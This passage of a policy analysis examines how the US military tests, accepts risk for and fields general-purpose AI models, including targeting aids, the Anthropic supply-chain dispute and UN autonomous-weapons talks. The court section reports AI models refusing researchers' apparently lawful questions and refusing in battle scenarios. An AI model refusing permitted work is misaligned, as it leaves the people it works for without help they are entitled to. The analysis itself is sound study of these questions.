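Anything outside the plan, such as a tool that sends orders, would need a full test and a new approval. The plan doesn't detect changes, but it lets officials decide what evidence to require before a deadline puts them under pressure to accept less. It depends on the supplier announcing its changes, and it doesn't cover unplanned changes, such as those from stored memory. For these, Richard and colleagues suggest a rule, modelled on those in aviation and nuclear power, that reopens approval when behaviour changes too much. They consider the threshold unresolved.

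### What use in war can't teach

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's document is a discussion paper and sets no policy.

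That exchange works only if errors come to light after release. A hospital often eventually learns what was wrong with a patient, but after a strike, a headquarters may never learn who was in the building. It is even less likely to find out about a target that the model left off the list. Officers also see results only for the plans they carried out, so they get no evidence about whether a rejected plan would have worked.

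If users notice only a share r of the failures, a record of n requests with no reported failures gives a weaker limit:

failure rate < 3 ÷ (n × r)

With 3,000 requests and users who notice one failure in five, the limit is 0.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If the report about the Chinese ship had gone into a file, perhaps nobody would have counted it as a failure. Testers can estimate r, the share of failures that users notice, by planting known errors in training, but it will probably be lower in combat, when people are tired and short of time.

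The lessons may also come too late. Four analysts spending ten minutes on each target would need about a week to check the 1,000 or so that Claude reportedly generated on the first day of the Iran campaign, even if they could establish the truth that quickly. By then, US forces would have carried out about 2,400 more strikes at the campaign's average rate.

The first units to use a new version therefore take the greatest risk, and later users benefit from what those units learn. Commanders can reduce that risk by starting with work where mistakes do little harm. This doesn't work for failures that appear only in combat, where the first people harmed may be the unit's own soldiers or civilians near a target.

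## How is the remaining uncertainty recorded and accepted?

Before the first units use a system, someone has to accept responsibility for what testers still don't know about it. The American armed forces have a long-standing procedure for accepting physical hazards, such as a rocket motor that might ignite during loading. It works well when engineers can estimate how likely an accident is.

### Signing for a known hazard

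The procedure is in MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. ANSI's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, lists it as the most recent edition, and AcqNotes, a reference site for defence buyers, dates the current text to 27 September 2023. Contractors have to follow it only if their contract requires it.

Engineers list the hazards and give each one a severity category and a probability level. A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss above $10 million. The lesser categories are critical, marginal and negligible. The matrix below comes from a 2012 briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association. Its second column gives the standard's suggested probabilities of an accident during an item's life.

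| Probability | Chance over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
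| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determines which official, called the risk acceptance authority, must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard. Under the acquisition rules that NDIA quotes, the service's top acquisition official signs for High risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes for Serious ones, and the programme manager for Medium and Low ones. The Pentagon has rewritten those rules since 2012, so details may have changed. According to AcqNotes, a representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. If experience in service reveals a new hazard or a higher risk, an official has to accept the revised risk.

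Engineers often work out the probability with a fault tree, a diagram of the smaller failures that would have to combine to cause the accident. Suppose a rocket motor ignites during loading only if a safety switch fails and stray current reaches the igniter. If the switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing over its life, the current has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the igniter, and the two events are independent, the combined chance is 1 in 10 million. The matrix rates this improbable but catastrophic accident as Medium risk, which the programme manager can accept. It never rates a potentially fatal hazard below Medium unless engineers eliminate it.

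### An untested behaviour has no probability

Engineers can't build a useful fault tree for a language model that lists a school as a barracks, because the model has no part with a known failure rate, such as a switch or igniter, that would explain the mistake. NDIA describes qualitative analysis, or expert judgement, as an option for programmes with little or no failure data and for rapid purchases. Most purchases of general-purpose models probably fit both descriptions.

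That judgement can change who has the authority to accept the risk. Suppose a targeting aid assesses 200 vehicles a day for a year, or 73,000 in all, and has passed 3,000 independent trials without a failure. By the rule of three, it could still make up to 73 serious mistakes in the year. A cautious engineer would enter "frequent", which makes the risk High and sends it to the top acquisition official. A colleague who thinks such mistakes very unlikely could enter "improbable", and the programme manager could then accept the risk. The test results fit both entries. Showing by trials alone that the mistake is improbable would take about 219 billion trials without a failure.

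The acceptance rule also covers only known hazards, so a team that doesn't look for failures has no risks to sign for. A short hazard list may show only that the team didn't look very hard. Under the Department of Defense's AI manual, testers should quantify risks "where possible" and evaluate the consequences of errors, but the manual excludes generative AI.

### How the standard treats software

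Nobody can estimate the probability of a software failure from historical data as they can for hardware, so for software the standard uses the program's degree of control over the hazard instead. The more control the program has, and the worse the possible accident, the more rigorous the analysis and testing must be. If the team does not do that work, it must record a risk level set in advance. The table shows how this works when the possible accident is fatal.

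| Software's role | Required work | Risk if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can intervene in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth | High |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | The same | High |
| Redundant: several independent safeguards cover each hazard | Analyse requirements, architecture and design, and test safety in depth | Serious |
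| Influential: supplies information for an operator's decision, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth | Medium |

A method that counts missing work against the system suits a language model better than a guessed probability. Buyers of a commercial model can't finish analysing its design because the developer doesn't disclose enough of it. Reading the code that runs the model wouldn't help much either, because the behaviour comes from the trained parameters.

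But the result depends on how the programme classifies the software. A team might call a targeting aid "influential" because an officer makes the final decision. The incomplete work would then be a Medium risk, which the programme manager could accept. If one tired officer is the only safeguard and a new target arrives every 86 seconds, a safety engineer could reasonably argue for a higher category. The standard doesn't specify how thorough an officer's check must be to count as a safeguard.

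### Risks with numbers and risks without them

Residual uncertainty is what testers still don't know when testing stops and units start using the system. Commanders need to know whether testers measured a risk, put a limit on it or never thought of it:

| Kind | Example from a headquarters assistant | What testers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | It misjudged 33 of 333 conflicting reports | An estimated failure rate of about 10 percent, with its margin of error |
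| Bounded but not observed | It invented no grid references in 3,000 trials | A rate below 0.1 percent, if service resembles the trials |
| Never considered | An analyst asks it to turn a chatbot's answer into an official intelligence report | Nothing specific |

The matrix works for measured risks. For a bounded risk, officials also need to know the trial conditions, because the limit no longer applies if those conditions change.

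Nobody can quantify the risk of a specific behaviour that no one has considered. Testers can use red-teaming results to estimate how many new kinds of failure a further search would find, but not how serious they would be. Commanders can prepare for surprises by limiting what the system may do, deciding in advance who can switch it off and keeping an earlier version ready.

### The argument from test to field

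An assurance case can record all of this in one place. It contains claims about what the system does, evidence from tests, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claims. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents. A programme can run every required test and file every result without showing that the system will behave in service as it did in testing.

A claim might be that an assistant recommends a route over a destroyed bridge less than once in 1,000 requests, and the evidence might be 3,000 trials in which it never did so. The argument might be that the trials used the same model, tools and instructions as the fielded assistant, that the requests came from a recent exercise, and that two logistics officers marked the answers. Each part of this argument can fail. The supplier may update the model, the enemy may destroy bridges faster than in the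 exercise, or the officers may have marked the answers against an outdated survey. In any of these cases, the same trials would no longer support the claim.

Richard and colleagues think that public evidence cannot support broad claims, such as "the agent is safe for command and control". They think narrower claims, such as those about an agent kept to a limited mission, could be supported if the methods mature. To handle the remaining uncertainty, they propose giving each approval an owner and expiry conditions, and treating fielding as a decision that officials keep making.

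A written argument can also be falsely reassuring, because the people who write it usually want approval. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. An independent review found that the aircraft's safety case, a forerunner of the assurance case, had missed the dangers and rested on a general belief that the Nimrod was safe. Reviewers of an AI system should therefore look for reasons why the test results might not carry over to real use, and should not work for the programme that wants to field it.

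### What existing documents tell a commander

Commanders already receive, or could ask for, several documents about a model, but none was designed to show how often the system will fail at the job the unit gives it.

| Document | Who writes it | What a commander learns | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | Intended uses, known weaknesses and benchmark scores | Results with the unit's own documents, tools and instructions |
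| System card | The developer | Results of safety tests, for example on hacking or forbidden shortcuts | Performance on military tasks |
| Operational test report | Government testers | Whether typical users could do a mission with the system under stated conditions | Results for later versions and untested conditions |
| Operating limits | Engineers and safety officials | Where and how not to use the system | The failure rate inside the limits |
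| Security authorisation | An official responsible for a network | Whether the system may run on the network, and with what data | Whether its answers are right |

The test report comes closest to what a commander needs, but a language model may not have one. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Defense News, 2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that the drive to field weapons faster risks outpacing the office responsible for independent testing.

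When officials grant a chatbot security authorisation to handle sensitive data, they have judged that the network can protect the data, not that the chatbot's summaries are reliable. But the authorisation names an official who accepts the risk, and it usually has an expiry date or continuing checks. A statement about reliability could include these too.

### A one-page statement

Here is what such a statement could look like for an invented aid that labels vehicles as military or civilian and ranks the military ones for a targeting officer:

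| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Vehicle Adviser 3.2, with a fixed model version, fixed instructions, two named data feeds and no memory between sessions |
| Permitted use | Vehicles in open country, by day, in the eastern sector, up to 200 a day |
| Claim | It labels a civilian vehicle as military in fewer than 0.21% of assessments |
| Trials | 3,000 separate scenarios from two exercises, run once each and marked by two analysts |
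| Errors seen | Two, both among the 600 scenarios with conflicting reports |
| Upper limit (95% confidence) | 0.21% overall, 0.13% with consistent reports, 1.1% with conflicting reports |
| What the limit allows | About three errors a week before an officer checks |
| Officer's check | Officers caught 14 of 20 planted errors |
| Not tested | Towns, night, false reports planted by an enemy, officers more than 12 hours into a shift |
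| Search for unknown failures | 20 separate red teams found nine kinds, of which one team alone found four. Another similar team would find about 0.2 new kinds on average |
| Risk level | High (catastrophic, and frequent at the upper limit) |
| Expires | After 90 days, or on any change to the model, instructions or feeds, or if conflicting reports exceed 30% of a week's input, or after more than three confirmed errors in a week |
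| Accepted by | The service acquisition executive, with the user representative's agreement |
| Owner | Colonel R. Hale, head of the targeting cell, who may suspend use at once |

The statement gives the commander an upper limit on the errors and shows that both of the aid's errors in 3,000 cases came from conflicting reports. The supplier could describe the same trials as "99.9 percent accurate", which would leave out both facts. The overall limit also depends on conflicting reports staying at about a fifth of the input, so a rise in their share is one of the triggers.

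The weekly trigger has to catch real problems without constant false alarms. If the two errors in 3,000 trials reflect the true rate, the aid makes about one error a week and would make more than three by chance in only about one week in 65. The trigger would still miss errors that nobody noticed, so someone has to check a sample of the aid's answers.

Testers could fill in most of this page from data they already collect. The hardest entries are probably the officer's check, which requires people to plant errors, and the list of untested conditions, which is never complete. The owner named on the page also needs the authority to suspend the aid, because otherwise naming them would only show whom to blame.

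### Ten Pentagon projects

A Pentagon team could complete such a statement only if it had identified its risks, written testable requirements and arranged monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the Pentagon applies its policy on responsible AI. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. GAO asked ten components, including the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one project each, and these projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from June to August 2025, so some answers may be out of date.

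| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do requirements align with the department's responsible AI tenets? | Four no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor outputs after fielding? | Seven yes, three don't know |

Press accounts differ on the second answer. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story on KJZZ, reports that four officials said requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that no requirements matched the tenets in those four cases.

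Six of the ten offices had identified risks, as a careful office should. The four that hadn't are more worrying, although some of the ten projects were at an early stage and their offices may not have started looking. The three offices that didn't know about monitoring couldn't have written a reliable expiry trigger. These findings cover only one project per component, and GAO cautions that they don't generalise to the whole department.

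The department also has few people to help these teams. Only three of the ten authorised posts in its Responsible AI Division were filled as of February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter. The tenets are only a memo, not a binding instruction, as GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR.

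EconoTimes reports that nine of the ten components had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

Some components face problems that more staff wouldn't fix. The Air Force told GAO that suppliers weren't transparent about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post that summarises the review. A team in that position could still report its own trials, but it might not know when the supplier had changed the model and made the team's statement out of date.

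### Restrict, add a check or refuse

Suppose Colonel Hale's commander receives the statement on the Vehicle Adviser. Both errors came from conflicting reports, so the commander could restrict the aid to vehicles with consistent reports. The aid would then assess 160 vehicles a day, and the upper limit on its errors would fall from about three a week to 1.4. Officers would have to assess the other 40 vehicles themselves, and those are the hard cases, where they may have most wanted help.

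Another option is a check by a second officer. If that officer also caught 70 percent of errors, independently of the first, only 9 percent would get past both instead of 30 percent. But two officers who read the same persuasive explanation will tend to miss the same errors, so the second should work from the original images or reports without seeing the aid's label. At five minutes a vehicle, checking all 200 would take almost 17 hours a day, while checking only the 20 that officers propose to strike would take 100 minutes.

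The commander could also refuse to use the aid, which would make sense if the unit were about to enter a town, where nobody has tested it. Using it there might be defensible in an emergency, but the commander would know that the 0.21 percent limit no longer applied. Refusing is also risky because officers make mistakes too, so the statement would be more useful if it gave their error rate on the same scenarios.

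### Precaution in attack, and blame afterwards

The law of war requires commanders to take precautions before an attack. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. The American law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available and the danger to the unit.

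The Vehicle Adviser might be right about 99.9 percent of vehicles and still be wrong about a particular truck, so the commander should generally check another source if there is time. The statement can help the commander see where checking matters most. If the reports on a truck conflict, the limit is about eight times higher than if they agree, and an attack based on the aid's output alone would be harder to justify.

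Lawyers generally judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and a statement of the remaining uncertainty adds to that information. A commander who read that nobody had tested the aid at night, then used it at night without another check, would find it harder to claim that they had taken every feasible precaution. A commander who stayed within the permitted use and made the required checks would have better evidence of acting reasonably, even if the strike killed civilians. But following the statement wouldn't excuse ignoring other signs that the target was civilian.

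A war crime usually requires intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake based on a machine's advice would often not be one. The mistake could still lead to discipline for negligence, and the state could be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no one was convicted. No court appears to have ruled on a strike that relied on a general-purpose model.

Without a record, blame is likely to fall on the last officer who approved the target. A signed statement would show investigators who accepted the limit on errors, who left a condition untested and who kept the aid running after a trigger. But officials could protect themselves by listing almost every real battlefield condition as untested, which would pass the blame to any commander who used the aid. The user representative could prevent this by refusing to agree to a statement that doesn't cover the unit's planned use.

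## Is it justified to field a system that is only partly tested?

An official who has read a list of untested conditions still has to decide whether to use the system. No armed force has ever tested a weapon completely, so disputes about fielding general-purpose models are mostly about how much evidence is enough, how harmful it would be to wait, and who should decide.

### The case for speed

The Pentagon's leadership considers slow adoption more dangerous than fielding a partly tested system. Its January 2026 strategy therefore sets the 30-day deadline for new models and lets a board waive test requirements. In June the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The argument is roughly that an enemy with these tools will plan and strike faster, and that a force waiting for complete evidence would never stop waiting, because a newer model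 always arrives before testing is finished.

Three weeks of testing would take up more than half of a 38-day campaign like the one against Iran. In peacetime, the same delay does little harm because nobody is relying on the tool in a fight. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to accept thin evidence during a war, but a weak reason to skip tests before one.

A unit could also use last quarter's model in combat, which testers have had time to examine. It might lose little performance, since some of the average scores that Xu and Wu measured fell after an upgrade.

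Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but call removing them "necessary, but insufficient". They argue that military competition depends more on how widely a force can use a technology than on who fields the newest version first. Wide use takes trained people, clear policy and the means to evaluate models, and they see little sign of any of these growing. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in test staff or infrastructure. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office or funding for it. The demonstrations the department missed in July were meant to provide evidence that the strategy had delivered real capability.

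They also argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because soldiers stop using a tool whose failures surprise them. Elsewhere in the article they worry about the opposite, that officers will defer to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Whether users abandon a tool or over-trust it probably depends on whether they can see its mistakes, and often nobody notices a bad target on a list.

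Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. These 2025 results concern general knowledge, so they are poor evidence about a current model that works from a unit's own documents. Their article gives no case in which a lack of evaluation led to a military failure. The report about the Chinese ship, which became public a month later, may describe such a case, but it rests on anonymous sources.

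### Thresholds that already exist

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject the idea that AI needs a new and looser standard. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They trace existing safety practice to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr argued that engineers can estimate how likely a harm is, but society has to decide how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed that the risk to any one person should be no higher than the ordinary risks of daily life, which he put at about one death per 10,000 people a year.

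Engineers today often express such limits as safety integrity levels, which give the probability that a protective function fails when it is needed. The first two columns below come from Khlaaf and Myers West. The other two use the rule of three and the earlier assumption that an expert takes ten minutes to mark each answer.

| Level | Allowed probability of failure | Clean trials needed to show the upper end | Expert marking |
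|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 30 | 5 hours |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The invented Vehicle Adviser, with its limit of 0.21 percent, would reach level 2. The comparison is loose because these levels were meant for devices such as a valve that must close in an emergency, while a targeting aid can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it.

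After the Pentagon signed contracts for four commercial general-purpose models in 2025, Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that they would probably not meet the thresholds expected of systems in critical military roles. She based this on public information and evaluation results.

This is hard to reconcile with her own paper, in which she and Myers West argue that nobody can judge safety in the abstract and that general benchmarks can't show how a model will perform in command or targeting. If so, those benchmarks can't show that it would fail there either. The evidence does support the claim that nobody has publicly shown a general-purpose model meeting a defence threshold in a stated role. In safety engineering that is enough to withhold approval, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the system. The Pentagon's leaders in effect reverse that burden when they treat delay as the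 larger risk, and this is the two sides' main disagreement.

The American system safety standard also doesn't rule out fielding a risky system, because a senior official may accept even a High risk. A model that misses a threshold could therefore still reach units lawfully.

Khlaaf and Myers West care at least as much about who approves the risk. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to accept them to elected representatives and regulators. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now help set the tolerances for their own products, while commercial secrecy and military classification keep outsiders from checking. A defender of the Pentagon could reply that its leaders answer to an elected president and that Congress can legislate. But Congress can't easily debate a tolerable error rate for targeting advice when the department hasn't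 published one.

### Anthropic and the two kinds of unreliability

The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 it argued that frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google accepted lawful government use.

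Anthropic did not argue against fielding partly tested models in general. Central Command reportedly used Claude to rank targets, so the company's line was between advising on a strike and carrying one out.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on 3 March by formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to exclude its products from contracts. Two courts have now ruled:

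- In August a federal court in California struck down one designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judge also found it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind it defines a supply chain risk more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain* (2026) notes that it covers manipulation by "any person", where the first law requires an adversary.

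The government's argument in Washington was also about reliability, but the failure it feared was refusal. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon showed Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and warned that lives could be lost if it refused during an operation. The majority found that concern reasonable without having to find that Claude was less reliable than other models. The law firms' accounts include individual refusals but no refusal rate. Anthropic had since resolved those refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

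So Anthropic worried that a model would act when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon worried that it would fail to act when it should. Testers can measure both risks, but they have to measure them together, because a model that never refuses will also carry out mistaken orders. The little public evidence on refusals doesn't show that they are specific to Anthropic's models. In Li and colleagues' battle scenarios, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more often than Claude. Versions built for government may behave differently, but replacing one supplier with another doesn't remove the risk that worried the court.

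Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing among other things that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing would settle what the law allows the Pentagon to do to a supplier, but not how often any model refuses a lawful order or obeys a mistaken one.

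### Soldiers are not tested on everything either

Armies send recruits to war after a few months of training that can't include every street or every kind of vehicle. If that is acceptable for a person, the argument goes, it should be acceptable for a model that does the same job at least as well.

One reason to treat a partly tested model differently from a partly tested soldier is that a person's success on one task is better evidence about the next than a model's is. A soldier will also usually know when to stop and ask.

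Khlaaf and Myers West go further and exclude human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They argue that safety is about the harm a system does when it fails, separate from how well it does its job, and that models fail in ways people don't. A targeting aid might pick better targets than the average officer and still list a hospital as a target because of one odd phrase in a report.

That is a good reason not to rely on the average alone, but the comparison should still include people. Unless someone has measured the aid and the officers on the same cases, a commander can't tell whether refusing the aid will lead to more or fewer civilian deaths.

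A more specific objection is that one model repeats the same error in every unit that uses it. Suppose 100 headquarters each judge one vehicle a day. In the first case, an officer in each headquarters makes the judgment and is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. In the second case, all 100 use the same model, which misjudges one kind of vehicle in 100. Every headquarters sees the same kind on a given day, and the kind changes daily, so when the misjudged kind appears, all 100 are wrong at once.

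| | 100 officers | One model in 100 headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no errors | 37% | 99% |
| Errors on a typical year's worst day | 5 | 100 |

A model used at 100 headquarters could be right at all of them on almost every day and then wrong at all of them at once. A test that reported only the average would rate it as equal to separate judgements that were wrong just as often but at different times. The shared error is also harder to notice, because a commander who calls a neighbouring unit for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer and may take it as confirmation.

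Real cases lie between the two columns. Officers who learn from the same manual or rely on the same outdated map also share errors, and a model's answers vary from run to run.

Defenders of the model can reply that a shared error, once found, can be fixed everywhere. Suppose the misjudged vehicle now appears once a day in every headquarters, and people notice one error in 50. On average, the model will make 50 errors before anyone notices one, however many headquarters use it. That takes 50 days with one headquarters and half a day with 100. When an officer makes a mistake, by contrast, perhaps only that officer learns from the correction.

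The number of further errors depends on how quickly the warning spreads. If it takes a week to reach all 100 headquarters, they will make another 700 errors, compared with seven in a single headquarters. An order to stop trusting the aid on that vehicle can go out within hours, well before the supplier has a fix, which also needs its own tests.

The reply is much weaker against an enemy. Someone who discovers that a certain marking makes the model see a tank as a truck would save it for the first hours of an attack and use it against every headquarters at once, because using it earlier would reveal it. Units could limit the damage by using models from different suppliers, now that eight are available on the classified networks. But Wan and Wang found many of one model's failures by looking where other models had failed, which suggests that models share some weaknesses. Nobody appears to have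 published a measurement of how often different models make the same military mistake.

### Should the answer depend on the use?

A headquarters needs fairly little evidence to justify using a model for staff work, because most mistakes in a draft are easy to correct. But deciding what counts as staff work is difficult, as the case of the Chinese ship suggests. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on how people will use the model's answer, whatever the tool is called.

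Targeting advice needs much more evidence, about the officer as well as the model. If officers catch most errors planted in tests and have time to look at each target, a measured error rate in the model may be tolerable. If targets arrive faster than officers can check them, their approval adds very little, and the aid needs to meet something closer to the standard for an autonomous weapon.

How strict the standard for a system should be may depend on its surroundings as well as on whether it directly controls a weapon. In Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, a repost of an AFP interview, Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross weapons unit, describes warship defences that fire at incoming missiles while the crew supervises without approving each shot. He considers the risk relatively limited because the targets have identifiable signatures and the ship is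 on the high seas. He worries more about munitions that search for an enemy radar and dive onto it, since the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use.

A missile defence system only needs to recognise missiles, though, and its makers can build and test software that does just that, without a general-purpose model. A language model's breadth is useful to military staff but adds little to a weapon, and it brings untested behaviour. Of the three uses, weapon control would require a buyer to give up the most test evidence for the least benefit.

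The critics and the test specialists nearly agree on what a buyer may reasonably claim. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never vehicles in general. They would have developers do the same with models, claim by claim. Richard and colleagues also prefer narrow claims about agents. On this view, the Vehicle Adviser's statement could justify using the system in open country by day, but not in towns.

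Narrow claims take more testing in total, because each role needs its own evidence. If eight suppliers each released four versions a year, testers would face 32 versions. At 500 hours of marking per version, a single role would need 16,000 hours a year, or about eight experts working full time. Ten roles would need 80 experts, while the Pentagon's operational test office has 46 people in all. The services also have test organisations, and comparing each version with the last would greatly reduce the marking. A force could also approve fewer versions. Even so, this workload is the strongest support for Kane and Chaudhry's complaint, since replacing models often and using many suppliers requires more evaluators, and the Pentagon has cut their number.

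### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict all others. Gisel stressed that the ICRC does not want to ban all automation. He also pointed out that a person may surrender or be wounded after a soldier activates a weapon but before it fires, and the weapon may not take that into account.

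A ban on unpredictable weapons needs a test of predictability, and states have not agreed on one. Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland. According to Liivoja, a UN group of government experts repeatedly considered requiring autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree. He says the standard has a basis in the existing law of war and engineers can assess it, but the term is open-ended, criteria are hard to set in advance, and armed forces want to be unpredictable to their enemies. He recommends that any treaty spell out what predictability requires.

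He also distinguishes technical from operational predictability. An anti-personnel mine is technically predictable because it will explode when someone steps on it, but operationally unpredictable because nobody knows who that will be. A language model controlling a weapon might be the reverse if the weapon were confined to an area with no civilians. Nobody could predict each choice the model made, but a commander could still limit the harm.

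The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that lawful use requires human control and judgement. The report no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening it.

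The report's definition of an autonomous weapon could still bring more software under review. It covers a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this may include parts of a network that only feed information to the weapon, and that states might then have to review those parts under Article 36. A language model that passes targets to an autonomous drone could be one of them. Its owner would then need to know the model's error rates, and no American manual yet explains how to measure them.

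The review conference of the UN weapons convention, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, left these matters open. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that they chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The ICRC regretted the missed chance and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

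Press accounts of the conference mention no decision on predictability or testing, but the experts could still write both into the instrument. For instance, they could require a state to declare the conditions in which it will use a weapon and to show from tests how often the weapon fails in those conditions. Testers could then check whether the weapon is "adequately predictable".
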